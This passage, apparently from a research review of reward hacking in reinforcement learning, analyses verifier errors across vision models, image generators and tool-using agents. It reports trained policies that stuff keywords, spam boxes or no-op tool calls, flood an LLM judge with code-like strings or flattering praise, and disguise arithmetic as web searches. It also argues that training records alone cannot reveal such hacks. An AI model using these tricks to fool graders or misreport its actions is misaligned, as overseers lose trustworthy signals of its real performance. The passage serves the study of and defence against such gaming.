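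Other added rewards helped. One set paid for naming the type of chart and reconstructing its data table. Another compared the policy's reasoning steps with a reference solution written by a much larger model. Averaged over the six benchmarks in the study, accuracy was 48.6% before training when the model had to give its reasoning. It was 49.3% after training with the basic rewards, 61.1% with the chart-type and table rewards added, and 65.2% with the step reward as well. (The untrained model did much better when it answered directly, at 62.9%.)

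The step reward resembles the process reward models that failed in mathematics, but its design removes some of their weaknesses. It compares the first three steps with the reference one by one, then the remaining steps as a whole, so extra steps don't earn extra reward. Sinha and colleagues also changed how GRPO scales rewards, dividing by the standard deviation only when it is above 1, so a tiny difference in a bonus can't decide the whole update. Either choice could have prevented hacking, but no run tests them separately.

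### Checking for visual evidence

A policy can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. A natural second check is whether the response mentions what is in the picture. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this check in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. The task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse unsafe ones.

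The original reward was based on whether the policy chose correctly between answering and refusing, and on word overlap with a reference answer. For the added check, a larger model listed about 19 things visible in each training image. The policy received a bonus for naming them and a penalty for words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer. The oracle, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged what share of responses were hacks.

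| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without evidence check | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With evidence check | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Hacking increased at all four sizes. The increases are small, 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions, but it would be a mild coincidence for all four differences to go the same way by chance.

Yao and colleagues blame keyword stuffing, and the bonus does make stuffing an easy way to earn reward. It grows with the square root of the share of listed items that a response names, so naming 4 of 19 earns nearly half the maximum. But the oracle's instructions define hacking mainly as needless refusals and generic answers, and an increase in those is not direct evidence that the policy was stuffing its answers with object names.

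On chart questions, they replaced the word list with a judge that looked at the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence checks help only if the verifier is reliable. This may well be true, but they never compared the two checks on the same task. The judge was also the same model as the oracle, so the policy may partly have learned what that model scores highly.

Word matching is not always harmful either. With an earlier version of the reward that used no reference answer, 42.6% of the 2B policy's responses were hacks. A later version, which added overlap with a reference answer and had smaller incentives to refuse, reduced this to 25.5%. A policy can name objects in a picture without answering the question, but it is harder to match most of a reference answer just by naming objects.

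### Surplus boxes in object detection

In object detection, adding a term to the reward stopped a hack that the original reward had caused. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw boxes around the objects named in a prompt. They first used mean average precision (mAP) as the reward, a standard score that should fall when a model reports objects that aren't there.

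However, the scoring software ignored any category with no object in the image. The prompts named both present and absent objects, so the software did not penalize boxes for the absent ones. The policy learned to report every category in the prompt, often with duplicate boxes, and its outputs became very long.

Shen and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty for surplus boxes:

$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{pred}}}\right)\cdot \text{mAP}$$

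Here *n*<sub>true</sub> is the number of real objects and *n*<sub>pred</sub> the number of boxes. If an image has 4 objects and the policy draws 10 boxes, it keeps only 40% of its reward.

| Reward | mAP on COCO | Score on OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| mAP with penalty | 21.1 | 31.0 |

COCO and OVDEval are detection benchmarks. The COCO test has the model look for all 80 of its categories, so the surplus boxes lower the policy's score there. Training on the original reward left the model worse than it was before training, but training with the penalty made it much better. The penalty only scales down the existing reward, so it doesn't give the policy a new way to increase its reward.

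Adding many reward terms can also cause problems even without hacking. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), a reward with six terms and 15 adjustable parameters made training unstable, partly because the terms cancelled one another. Training was stable with a simpler reward that combined the final box's overlap with the correct box and a small bonus for valid formatting.

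### Image generators

When the policy produces the image itself, a narrow verifier changes how it looks. *GDRO* (2026) shows examples from image generators trained with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Generators trained against a text reader made the lettering larger, bolder and straighter, and dropped other parts of the scene. Those trained on an object-matching test drifted towards flat drawings on plain backgrounds. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), human evaluators found that a text-reader reward made images match the prompt better but look less attractive.

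In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of combining such rewards. They trained Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can generate images, with rewards from a model of human preferences, an object detector, or both. They then added a judge that looks for distorted objects. GPT-4o, which supplied none of the rewards, graded the images on the WISE benchmark. The overall score is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetics.

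| Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| Preference model | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| Both | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| Both, with distortion judge | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

Neither reward alone improved the 7B model's overall score, but the two together did. The preference model encouraged vivid, oversaturated pictures that drifted from the prompt, and the detector encouraged plain scenes with the object in the middle. Each probably made the other's shortcut less profitable. (A smaller 1B version improved with either reward, and more with both.)

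The combination still produced malformed rackets and duplicated limbs, because neither reward could detect them reliably. Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with one clean and one distorted image. The preference model scored the clean image higher in only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The distortion judge, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 images, preferred the clean image in 80% of pairs.

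Adding this judge raised the overall score in all five reward combinations tested, at both model sizes. The gain was small when the 7B model already had both other rewards, because realism rose but aesthetics fell.

A second reward may also only postpone the problem. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that adding a preference model to an object-matching reward produced richer scenes and delayed the hacking. But with long enough training, the model could still come to rely on shortcuts, so the paper recommends stopping training early.

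## Agents: a self-review tool and a judge of tool calls

Agents work by calling tools, so developers can reward the calls as well as the result. The step judge for the video-editing agent rewarded calls, and when its weight was fixed, the agent kept inspecting footage until it ran out of turns. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent trained to turn business briefs into presentations ended up spending every turn on a tool that reviews the slides made so far.

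### A review tool that never fails

The agent has up to 35 turns per brief and 14 tools, for jobs such as searching the web, writing an outline and creating a slide. The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained with GRPO. A quality score *Q* between 0 and 1 combines six measures, which range from simple rules about word counts to Claude Opus 4.6's opinion of the design. Each action earns

$$r = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + b$$

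where the bonus *b* is 0.01 for an action that succeeds, 0.1 for finishing the presentation and −0.02 for an action that fails.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe this as potential-based shaping, which is the safe kind of reward shaping. That description fits the part of the reward based on the change in quality, but not the bonus, which is given for any successful action even if the presentation doesn't improve. The review tool changes nothing and always reports success, even when there are no slides to review.

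| Training steps | Quality | Briefs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned Qwen 7B) | 0.544 | 70.8% |
| 200 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

At step 300, the agent made two useful calls and then reviewed the empty deck 33 times. At step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns, earning 0.01 each time for a total of 0.35. Meanwhile, the average training reward had risen from −0.95 to about −0.1, so training appeared to be working. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first interpreted the variation in reward around step 300 as a sign of diverse behaviour, and discovered the collapse only when they ran the checkpoints on real briefs.

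### Why reviewing was the safe choice

The penalties during training were much larger than −0.02. A call that failed cost 1, and output that the environment couldn't read as a call cost 2. Suppose that creating a slide raises quality by 0.1 and works with probability *p*. Its average reward is then

$$p\,(0.1 + 0.01) - (1 - p) = 1.11p - 1$$

A review always earns 0.01, so creating the slide is better on average only if it works more than 91% of the time. If the penalty for a failure were only 0.02, a 23% success rate would be enough.

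However, GRPO does not compare averages like this. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam sampled only two outputs per prompt, so the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference between them. If one output creates a slide and the other reviews the deck, the first gets the +1 whenever its call works, so training favors creating slides if those calls work more than half the time. They may well not have worked that often early in training. We would expect an average reward of −0.95 if nearly every call failed, or if about half of the outputs were unreadable.

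The training curve suggests an even simpler explanation. The reward in training probably included neither the bonus nor the change in quality. The best batches averaged exactly 0.000, which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to successful reviews, but with the bonus those batches should have averaged 0.010. All the other minimums and maximums they report are multiples of 1/16, as they would be if each batch had 16 outputs that scored 0, −1 or −2. Without the bonus and the change in quality, a new slide would have earned no more than a review when it worked and much less when it failed. This could also explain why training helped at first, since an agent that makes fewer invalid calls finishes more briefs.

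Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the small number of samples and the lack of a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without that drift penalty, many small updates can add up to a large change. They suggest subtracting reward for using tools that change nothing, or giving less reward each time the agent repeats one. They did not test any of this, and they did not train without the bonus. If the penalties caused the collapse, removing the bonus would not have prevented it.

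### Paying for the right calls

An alternative is to pay only for calls that the task needs. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tests two versions of this on chemistry questions, each of which has a reference list of tool calls. One reward was based on recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made. The other was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's calls that were on the list:

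$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here *P* is precision and *R* is recall. If a question needs three calls and the agent makes 18, including the right three, recall is 1 but F1 is 0.29. Both runs trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy for 100 steps.

| | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question (reference: 3.15) | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Recall of tools | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Precision of tools | 19.7% | 94.3% |
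| Questions on which the agent used up its calls without answering | 97% | 0% |

The policy trained on recall alone called almost everything, and half of its calls were repeats, because an extra call could never lower its reward. Adding precision to the reward penalized unnecessary calls and stopped this behavior.

A further check, on the values in the final answer, did not help. It required each number to match the tool's output exactly, but only 57% did, while 92% were within 1%, so the check rejected many answers that were right for practical purposes. It added noise, but the policy did not game it. The run with this check was the least stable of the F1 runs.

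*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) also starts from a recall reward and handles extra calls by setting a budget. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, and the agent gets a penalty for exceeding it. Removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points.

Another option is to reward tool use only when the result is correct, much as Dr. Kernel multiplied its speed bonus by correctness. *OpenReward* (2025) does this for a model that uses tools to grade long pieces of work. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the result, and too little when only the outcome was rewarded.

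This condition stops the policy from collecting tool rewards on failed attempts, but it can't stop unnecessary calls in attempts that would have succeeded anyway. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), agents that answer questions about images received a bonus for successful tool use. The bonus raised the share of attempts with at least one tool call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy hardly improved.

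*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) proposes a judge that can only subtract reward. GPT-5 Nano reads the question and the tool call, and flags the call as unnecessary if a competent model could have answered without that tool. Each flagged call lowers the reward, and the policy can't gain reward from the judge by adding calls. The judge may still wrongly flag useful calls, which would train the policy to avoid tools it needs.

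None of these rewards checks whether the agent uses what the tools return. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls it "tool-call hacking" when a policy makes well-formed calls and gets the answer right, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the results. A typical sign is reliance on one tool, or one fixed form of call, whatever the question.

OpenAI found a related behaviour, which it calls calculator hacking, in its released models. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes it as reward hacking and reports that, in GPT-5.1, it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of 11.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. The researchers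 had predicted only 1.7 for GPT-5.4 by having the new model answer old conversations. The prediction was too low mostly because their simulation didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough. These figures don't show what in training caused the behaviour.

### A judge for the text inside a call

A program can compare tool names and identifiers with a reference, but many calls also contain free text, such as the body of an email. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) combines checks for both. Its agents work in a simulated phone with apps for email, chats, calendars and shopping. The verifier ignores calls that only read information and compares those that change something, including messages to the user, with a reference list.

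The verifier first checks that the agent used the right tools the right number of times. It then tries to match each reference action to one of the agent's. Hard checks require exact values where only one value is right, such as the identifier of the email to answer. Soft checks use a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to judge whether free text is equivalent to the reference text. The verifier also checks the order of the actions and, for some tasks, their timing. An attempt earns the reward only if every reference action has a match, so an attempt that fails any one check gets no reward.

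Froger and colleagues compared this verifier with the same language model judging whole attempts alone, on 450 attempts that people had labelled.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Hard and soft checks | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The combination accepts far fewer wrong attempts and more of the correct ones. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on vetoes, because the model now only has to compare short pieces of text rather than judge everything at once.

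When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of the verifier, the agent found an exploit in the search tasks, where it had to look something up and send the user the answer. That message was the only action the verifier examined, and every search task required exactly one message, so the hard checks had almost nothing to reject. The reward therefore depended almost entirely on how the language model graded the message's text.

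The agent learned to fill the message with code-like strings, which grew more complex during training. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent began with an ordinary sentence and then wrote a long series of nested "if" conditions, as though a program would later work out the name. The judge accepted the message even though it named nobody. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same platform, gives the same explanation as Froger and colleagues, that the strings overwhelmed the judge.

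The same trick would be much less useful in a task such as replying to three particular emails, because the agent would still have to find the right three emails to pass the hard checks, and that is much of the work.

Froger and colleagues added another soft check, which applies the same test of writing style to every task. The exploit disappeared in later experiments, and they saw no further reward hacking. They don't publish hacking rates or accuracy for the runs before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

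This second check should help because it can only veto, so it can't add false positives, and because its job is easier. The first judge has to decide whether a confusing message means the same as the reference answer, while the style check only has to detect that the message is not something one would send to a person. That requires neither the reference answer nor a list of known exploits. An agent with the right answer loses little, because it can write a normal sentence.

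The style check is also a language model and may share some of the first judge's weaknesses. It doesn't catch wrong answers written in plain prose, so the first judge has to. The test on 450 attempts suggests that the first judge is much more reliable on ordinary text. But as with the mathematics fallback, its high precision was measured on honest attempts, which gives little evidence of how it handles text written to fool it.

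### Praise written for the judge

A policy can also try to persuade the judge directly. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to simulate agents' environments, for example by predicting what a real terminal would print after a given command. These predictions are hard to grade by exact match because details like timestamps vary, so a language model rated each one from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

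The policy learned to put praise in its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's prompt. Both raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

The team describes three countermeasures. First, for part of the data, a rule-based verifier runs code to check whether a prediction is correct. Second, the judge's prompt now separates content that has only one right value from content that may vary, and requires an exact match for the fixed content, so praise in its place earns no reward. Third, a parser passes only the prediction to the judge, so praise in the policy's reasoning has no effect.

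The team calls the rule-based verifier an anchor because praise can't influence it, but failing it only forfeits a fairly small bonus. The judge's average rating, multiplied by 5, gives a score from 5 to 25, while the rule gives 0 or 25, and the team combines the two in a ratio of 9 to 1. If that means weights of 0.9 and 0.1, passing the rule adds 2.5 points. Praise that makes a prediction fail the rule would still increase the total reward if it raised the judge's average rating by more than about 0.56, since 0.9 × 5 × 0.56 is roughly 2.5. The anchor reduces the gain from praise, but the exact-match instruction probably does more to prevent praise, because it removes the gain in the judge's rating.

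## How training spreads an error that the verifier accepts

The lone bracket in mathematics and the disabled test in code were rare outputs that a verifier happened to accept, and training made them common. Most verifier errors do not spread this way. Several recent papers use mathematical analysis and small controlled experiments to work out which errors spread.

### Errors at random

Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong output with the same probability *a* and rejects every correct output with the same probability *b*, whatever the output contains. A correct output then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference between them is Youden's index, the statistic that favoured the fallback over the veto:

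$$J = 1 - a - b$$

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the direction of learning depends only on this difference. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of wrong answers to a problem, *w*, changes during training. In the simplest version,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate.

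For example, a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.5. When half of the policy's answers are wrong, σ is about 0.5 with or without these errors, so the policy learns about half as fast as it would with a perfect verifier. Later in training, when only 5% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.22 for a perfect verifier and 0.47 for this one, so learning is more than four times slower. By then, most of the answers this verifier rejects are correct, while a perfect verifier would reject only the wrong ones. The policy may eventually reach the same accuracy, but not within the number of steps a developer can run.

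Rad and colleagues tested the theory by randomly flipping unit test verdicts while training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They did five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
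| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The reversal below zero matches the theory. The runs were too short to test its other prediction, that the noisy runs with a positive *J* would eventually catch up with the clean one.

The equation can explain why the two settings with a *J* of 0.3 gave different results. At the start, about 87% of answers were wrong. At that rate, σ is 0.44 if all the verifier's errors are false positives and 0.19 if they are all false negatives, so the policy should learn more than twice as fast in the second case. Intuitively, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer rewards only correct ones, even if it rarely gives a reward. On hard problems, then, false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same *J*.

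### Where the result for random errors fails

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report even more tolerance of errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and inverted all the test results for each group of outputs with a fixed probability. Compared with clean training, inverting 20% of groups lowered the validation score by less than 1 percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about 2 points. With few runs and only 90 validation problems, the loss at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points.

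Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* times its normal value, which is again *J*. Plesner and colleagues tested both kinds of inversion at a 10% rate. The best score dropped from 0.900 to 0.891 when they inverted whole groups, and to 0.864 when they inverted the results of individual outputs. *J* is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

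Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains at least part of the difference between inverting a whole group's scores and inverting a single score. Suppose all eight outputs in a group are correct. Inverting every score leaves the eight scores equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Inverting one score gives that output an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes the policy away from a correct program. But these comparisons rest on few runs. Plesner and colleagues also left a penalty for missing code blocks unchanged, so some of the apparent tolerance for errors may come from the policy learning the format.

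Some models tolerate much less noise. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although *J* is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model also changes the prediction. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward. Rad and colleagues show that this point depends on *J*, so more training won't close the gap.

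The most serious limitation is the assumption that errors are independent of the output's content. Egashira and colleagues caused collapses by planting errors that a policy could trigger. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with LLM judges that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, after which it declined while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The smaller judge's result was far worse than the result of randomly inverting 30% of groups, although both judges recognised over 90% of correct outputs. There was one run per judge, and nobody has identified what the policy exploited.

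### When hacks gain on correct outputs

A random error gives a wrong output a reward only some of the time, so correct outputs still earn more on average. But if a verifier always accepts a particular wrong output, that output earns as much as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They divide outputs into correct ones, hacks (wrong outputs that the verifier accepts) and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier accepts every correct output.

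Training raises the total probability of accepted outputs, but the reward is indifferent to how that total splits between correct outputs and hacks. Let *p<sub>H</sub>* and *p<sub>G</sub>* be the probabilities of hacks and correct outputs, *p* their sum and *q* the hacked share of accepted outputs. The log of the odds of a hack against a correct output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

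Each *s* is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make a group of outputs more likely: hacks for *s<sub>H</sub>*, correct outputs for *s<sub>G</sub>* and rejected outputs for *s<sub>N</sub>*. (Strictly, it is the gradient of the log of that group's probability.)

Moya and colleagues call the part before the plus sign leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs. For example, suppose a judge rejects most untidy answers, so the policy learns to write tidily. If the hacks are even tidier than the correct answers, this will raise the probability of hacks more than that of correct answers. When leakage is negative, learning the task makes hacks less likely relative to correct outputs.

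The part after the plus sign is the hack bias. Training reinforces hacks along with other outputs, so it shifts the policy towards hacks in proportion to their share. This term is never negative and tends to grow as hacks become more common, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

In a small simulated problem, Moya and colleagues set leakage to −1 at the start and the hack bias to 4*q*. Hacks should therefore grow relative to correct outputs if they start above 25% of accepted outputs. When hacks started at 10%, correct outputs became more common throughout training. When hacks started at 30%, correct outputs became more common at first and then less common, and at 50%, correct outputs declined from the start. The 25% threshold is specific to this problem. Changing only the features of the rejected outputs moved it, because those outputs affect leakage.

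A policy can improve even as hacks make up a larger share of the outputs that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 50% of outputs at first and 90% later, while the hacked share of accepted outputs doubles from 10% to 20%, correct outputs still rise from 45% to 72% of the total. While acceptance is rising, true performance falls only if the number of accepted hacks grows by more than the total number of accepted outputs.

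### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't, in general, detect hacking by studying the training run, even with a complete record of prompts, outputs, verdicts, probabilities and gradients.

The same verifier could be used in two cases, one where everything it accepts is correct and one where some of it is wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so the two runs are identical. A monitor that sees only the record of the run must therefore give the same answer in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first case or misses the hacks in the second.

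Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to find them. If the accepted outputs include both hacks and correct outputs, every hack could instead be correct and every correct output a hack, and the record would be the same. Any guess about whether a particular accepted output is a hack would therefore be right in one case and wrong in the other.

Under the same swap, a change to training that makes hacks rarer in one world makes correct outputs rarer in the other. So no method that uses only the record, including a penalty for drifting from the starting model, can guarantee fewer hacks without risking correct outputs.

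These proofs rule out guarantees, but success on particular tasks is still possible. Anyone who reads the outputs can see that a bracket is not the answer to a sum, because they know arithmetic that the verdicts don't contain. The limits also apply to adding a second verifier as a fallback or a veto, because the combination is itself a verifier and the same argument covers whatever it accepts. Adding a check can reduce the number of hacks, but the remaining hacks are no easier to detect from the new training record.

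### Auditing some of the accepted outputs

The missing information has to come from a more trusted source. In Moya and colleagues' method, an audit reveals whether an accepted output is really correct. Training then follows

$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\,P\,\nabla p_H$$

where *g* is the ordinary update from the verifier's reward, ∇*p<sub>H</sub>* is the direction that makes audited hacks more likely, and λ is the strength of the correction. *P* removes the part of the correction that would speed up or slow down the growth in acceptance.

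The correction includes *P* because hacks and correct outputs share parameters, so making hacks less likely can also make correct outputs less likely. When Moya and colleagues left *P* out in the simulated problem, correct outputs did become less likely at first. With *P*, the correction leaves the growth in total acceptance unchanged, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct outputs. They prove that the correction works at a given moment if the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to overcome the pull towards hacks. Partial coverage can also work if the audited hacks are similar enough to the unaudited ones.

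The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on a mix of 30% correct outputs, 30% hacks and 40% rejected outputs.

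| Training | Correct outputs on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs | 95.2% |
| GRPO, auditing all accepted outputs | 97.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs, so training looked almost perfect. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The setup was probably close to the best case for audits, since there was one obvious hack, it was common from the start, and the audits were never wrong. If a hack is rare, a random audit will often miss it, and if the auditor accepts the same errors as the verifier, auditing more outputs won't help.

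### Why hacking might be inherited

Copying the hint was a hack that worked on every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines how much it matters that a hack works on every prompt. It begins with a standard result that suggests training should not change the balance between hacks and correct outputs.

If training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with weight β, the best possible policy gives output *y* the probability

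$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward. All accepted outputs have the same reward, so their probabilities increase by the same factor and their ratio does not change. If the starting model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time, the ratio is 4 to 1. Training can raise these figures to at most 80% and 20%, assuming the verifier accepts nothing else. The hack fraction, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, stays at a fifth. The policy inherits it from the starting model.

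Real training takes many small steps instead of jumping to this optimum, and it often has no drift penalty. Because all prompts share the same parameters, learning to write a wrong answer on one prompt makes the policy more likely to write it on others.

Suppose the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on a fraction *u* of prompts, and the policy is equally likely to write it on all of them. Let *V* be the policy's average reward on each prompt. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − *V* where the verifier accepts it and −*V* where the verifier rejects it. The average over all prompts is

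$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

If the verifier accepts the answer on a quarter of prompts and the policy passes half the time, the average is −0.25, so training makes the answer less likely, even on prompts where the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts the answer on every prompt, training makes it more likely until the policy passes every time. Because *V* rises during training, an error can spread at first and then become less common.

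This rule is only a rough guide because it leaves out some of the ways prompts influence one another. A fuller calculation, using the model's actual probabilities and gradients, got the direction of other prompts' influence right for about 70% of the individual prompts that Li and colleagues examined. The rule also assumes the same pass rate on every prompt. A policy that passes easy problems and fails hard ones might learn to use a hack only on the hard ones, where the hack is worth more than an honest attempt.

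### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Every answer is one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate the probability of each string exactly instead of sampling. On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64. In every condition, the verifier accepted 1 of the 99 wrong strings on each problem, so *J* before training was 0.99.

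The starting model had an accuracy of 44.1% and a hack fraction of 0.128. When the verifier accepted each wrong string on only one problem, training raised accuracy to 97.4% and lowered the hack fraction to 0.025. When it accepted the same wrong string on every problem, training raised accuracy to 84.0% and the hack fraction to 0.160.

The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification. The final figure is an average of ten runs that ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the starting value. Li and colleagues had chosen the smallest learning rate that came close to the best verifier reward. The results were very different at larger learning rates. The table below gives the average change in the hack fraction over ten runs, using either exact gradients or GRPO with groups of eight sampled answers.

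| Method | Learning rate | Each string works on one problem | One string works on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact gradients | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact gradients | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact gradients | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

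In every row, hacking ends higher when the string works on all problems. The learning rate affects whether it ends above or below the starting level. With plain gradient descent, the policy ended up producing only the shared string, and accuracy fell to zero even though the verifier's *J* was 0.99. That *J* was calculated by weighting all wrong strings equally. Once the policy's only wrong output is the one the verifier accepts, the false-positive rate on the policy's outputs is 100% and *J* is zero.

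To test whether shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. The number of problems that accepted the string then made almost no difference, and the copies reached 95.9% accuracy when all 64 accepted it. Sharing parameters therefore seems to be the cause.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model moved the results back towards inheritance, as the theory predicts. The penalty was harmful when each string worked on only one problem, because training without it would have suppressed the hacks. A strong penalty kept the hack fraction at its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

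An error spreads most easily when the starting model already tends to make it on the same prompts where the verifier accepts it. In the main experiment, fine-tuning had taught the model to produce each wrong string mostly on the problems where the verifier accepted it. In a further test, the model was about equally likely to write the shared string on any problem, and training suppressed that string even when the verifier accepted it on half of the problems.

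### Inherited or amplified?

Earlier results on code seem to disagree about whether training amplifies hacking. Training hardly changed the share of false positives in Zhang's experiment with weak tests, but it made hacking common in some of Khalifa and colleagues' models, which could edit the test. Li and colleagues suggest that *u* explains the difference, since *u* is small for a gap in one task's tests and close to 1 for a disabled test.

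This is plausible, but nobody has measured *u* in either case, and Zhang's result doesn't exactly match the theory, which predicts that training should suppress an error that works on only one task. Zhang found little change. Perhaps the wrong programs differed so much that training had no single error to suppress. Results from a transformer that writes two-digit answers can't establish how this works in a language model, where a shared error may be a general strategy instead of an identical string.

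The experiment's most practical result is about which errors to fix. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted two wrong strings on each problem, one shared by all 64 problems and one unique to that problem. They then compared removing the shared string with removing all the unique strings. Each repair eliminated 64 false positives, so the two were equal by error count. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so the training reward would not have raised concern.

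| Learning rate | Accuracy advantage from removing the shared string |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 points |
| 0.003 | 38 points |

Not all of this advantage comes from sharing parameters. A control policy with separate parameters for each problem showed a gap of 6 points. That would account for most of the difference at the smaller learning rate but leave about 32 points unaccounted for at the larger one.

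## Experiments that vary the verifier and measure the true reward

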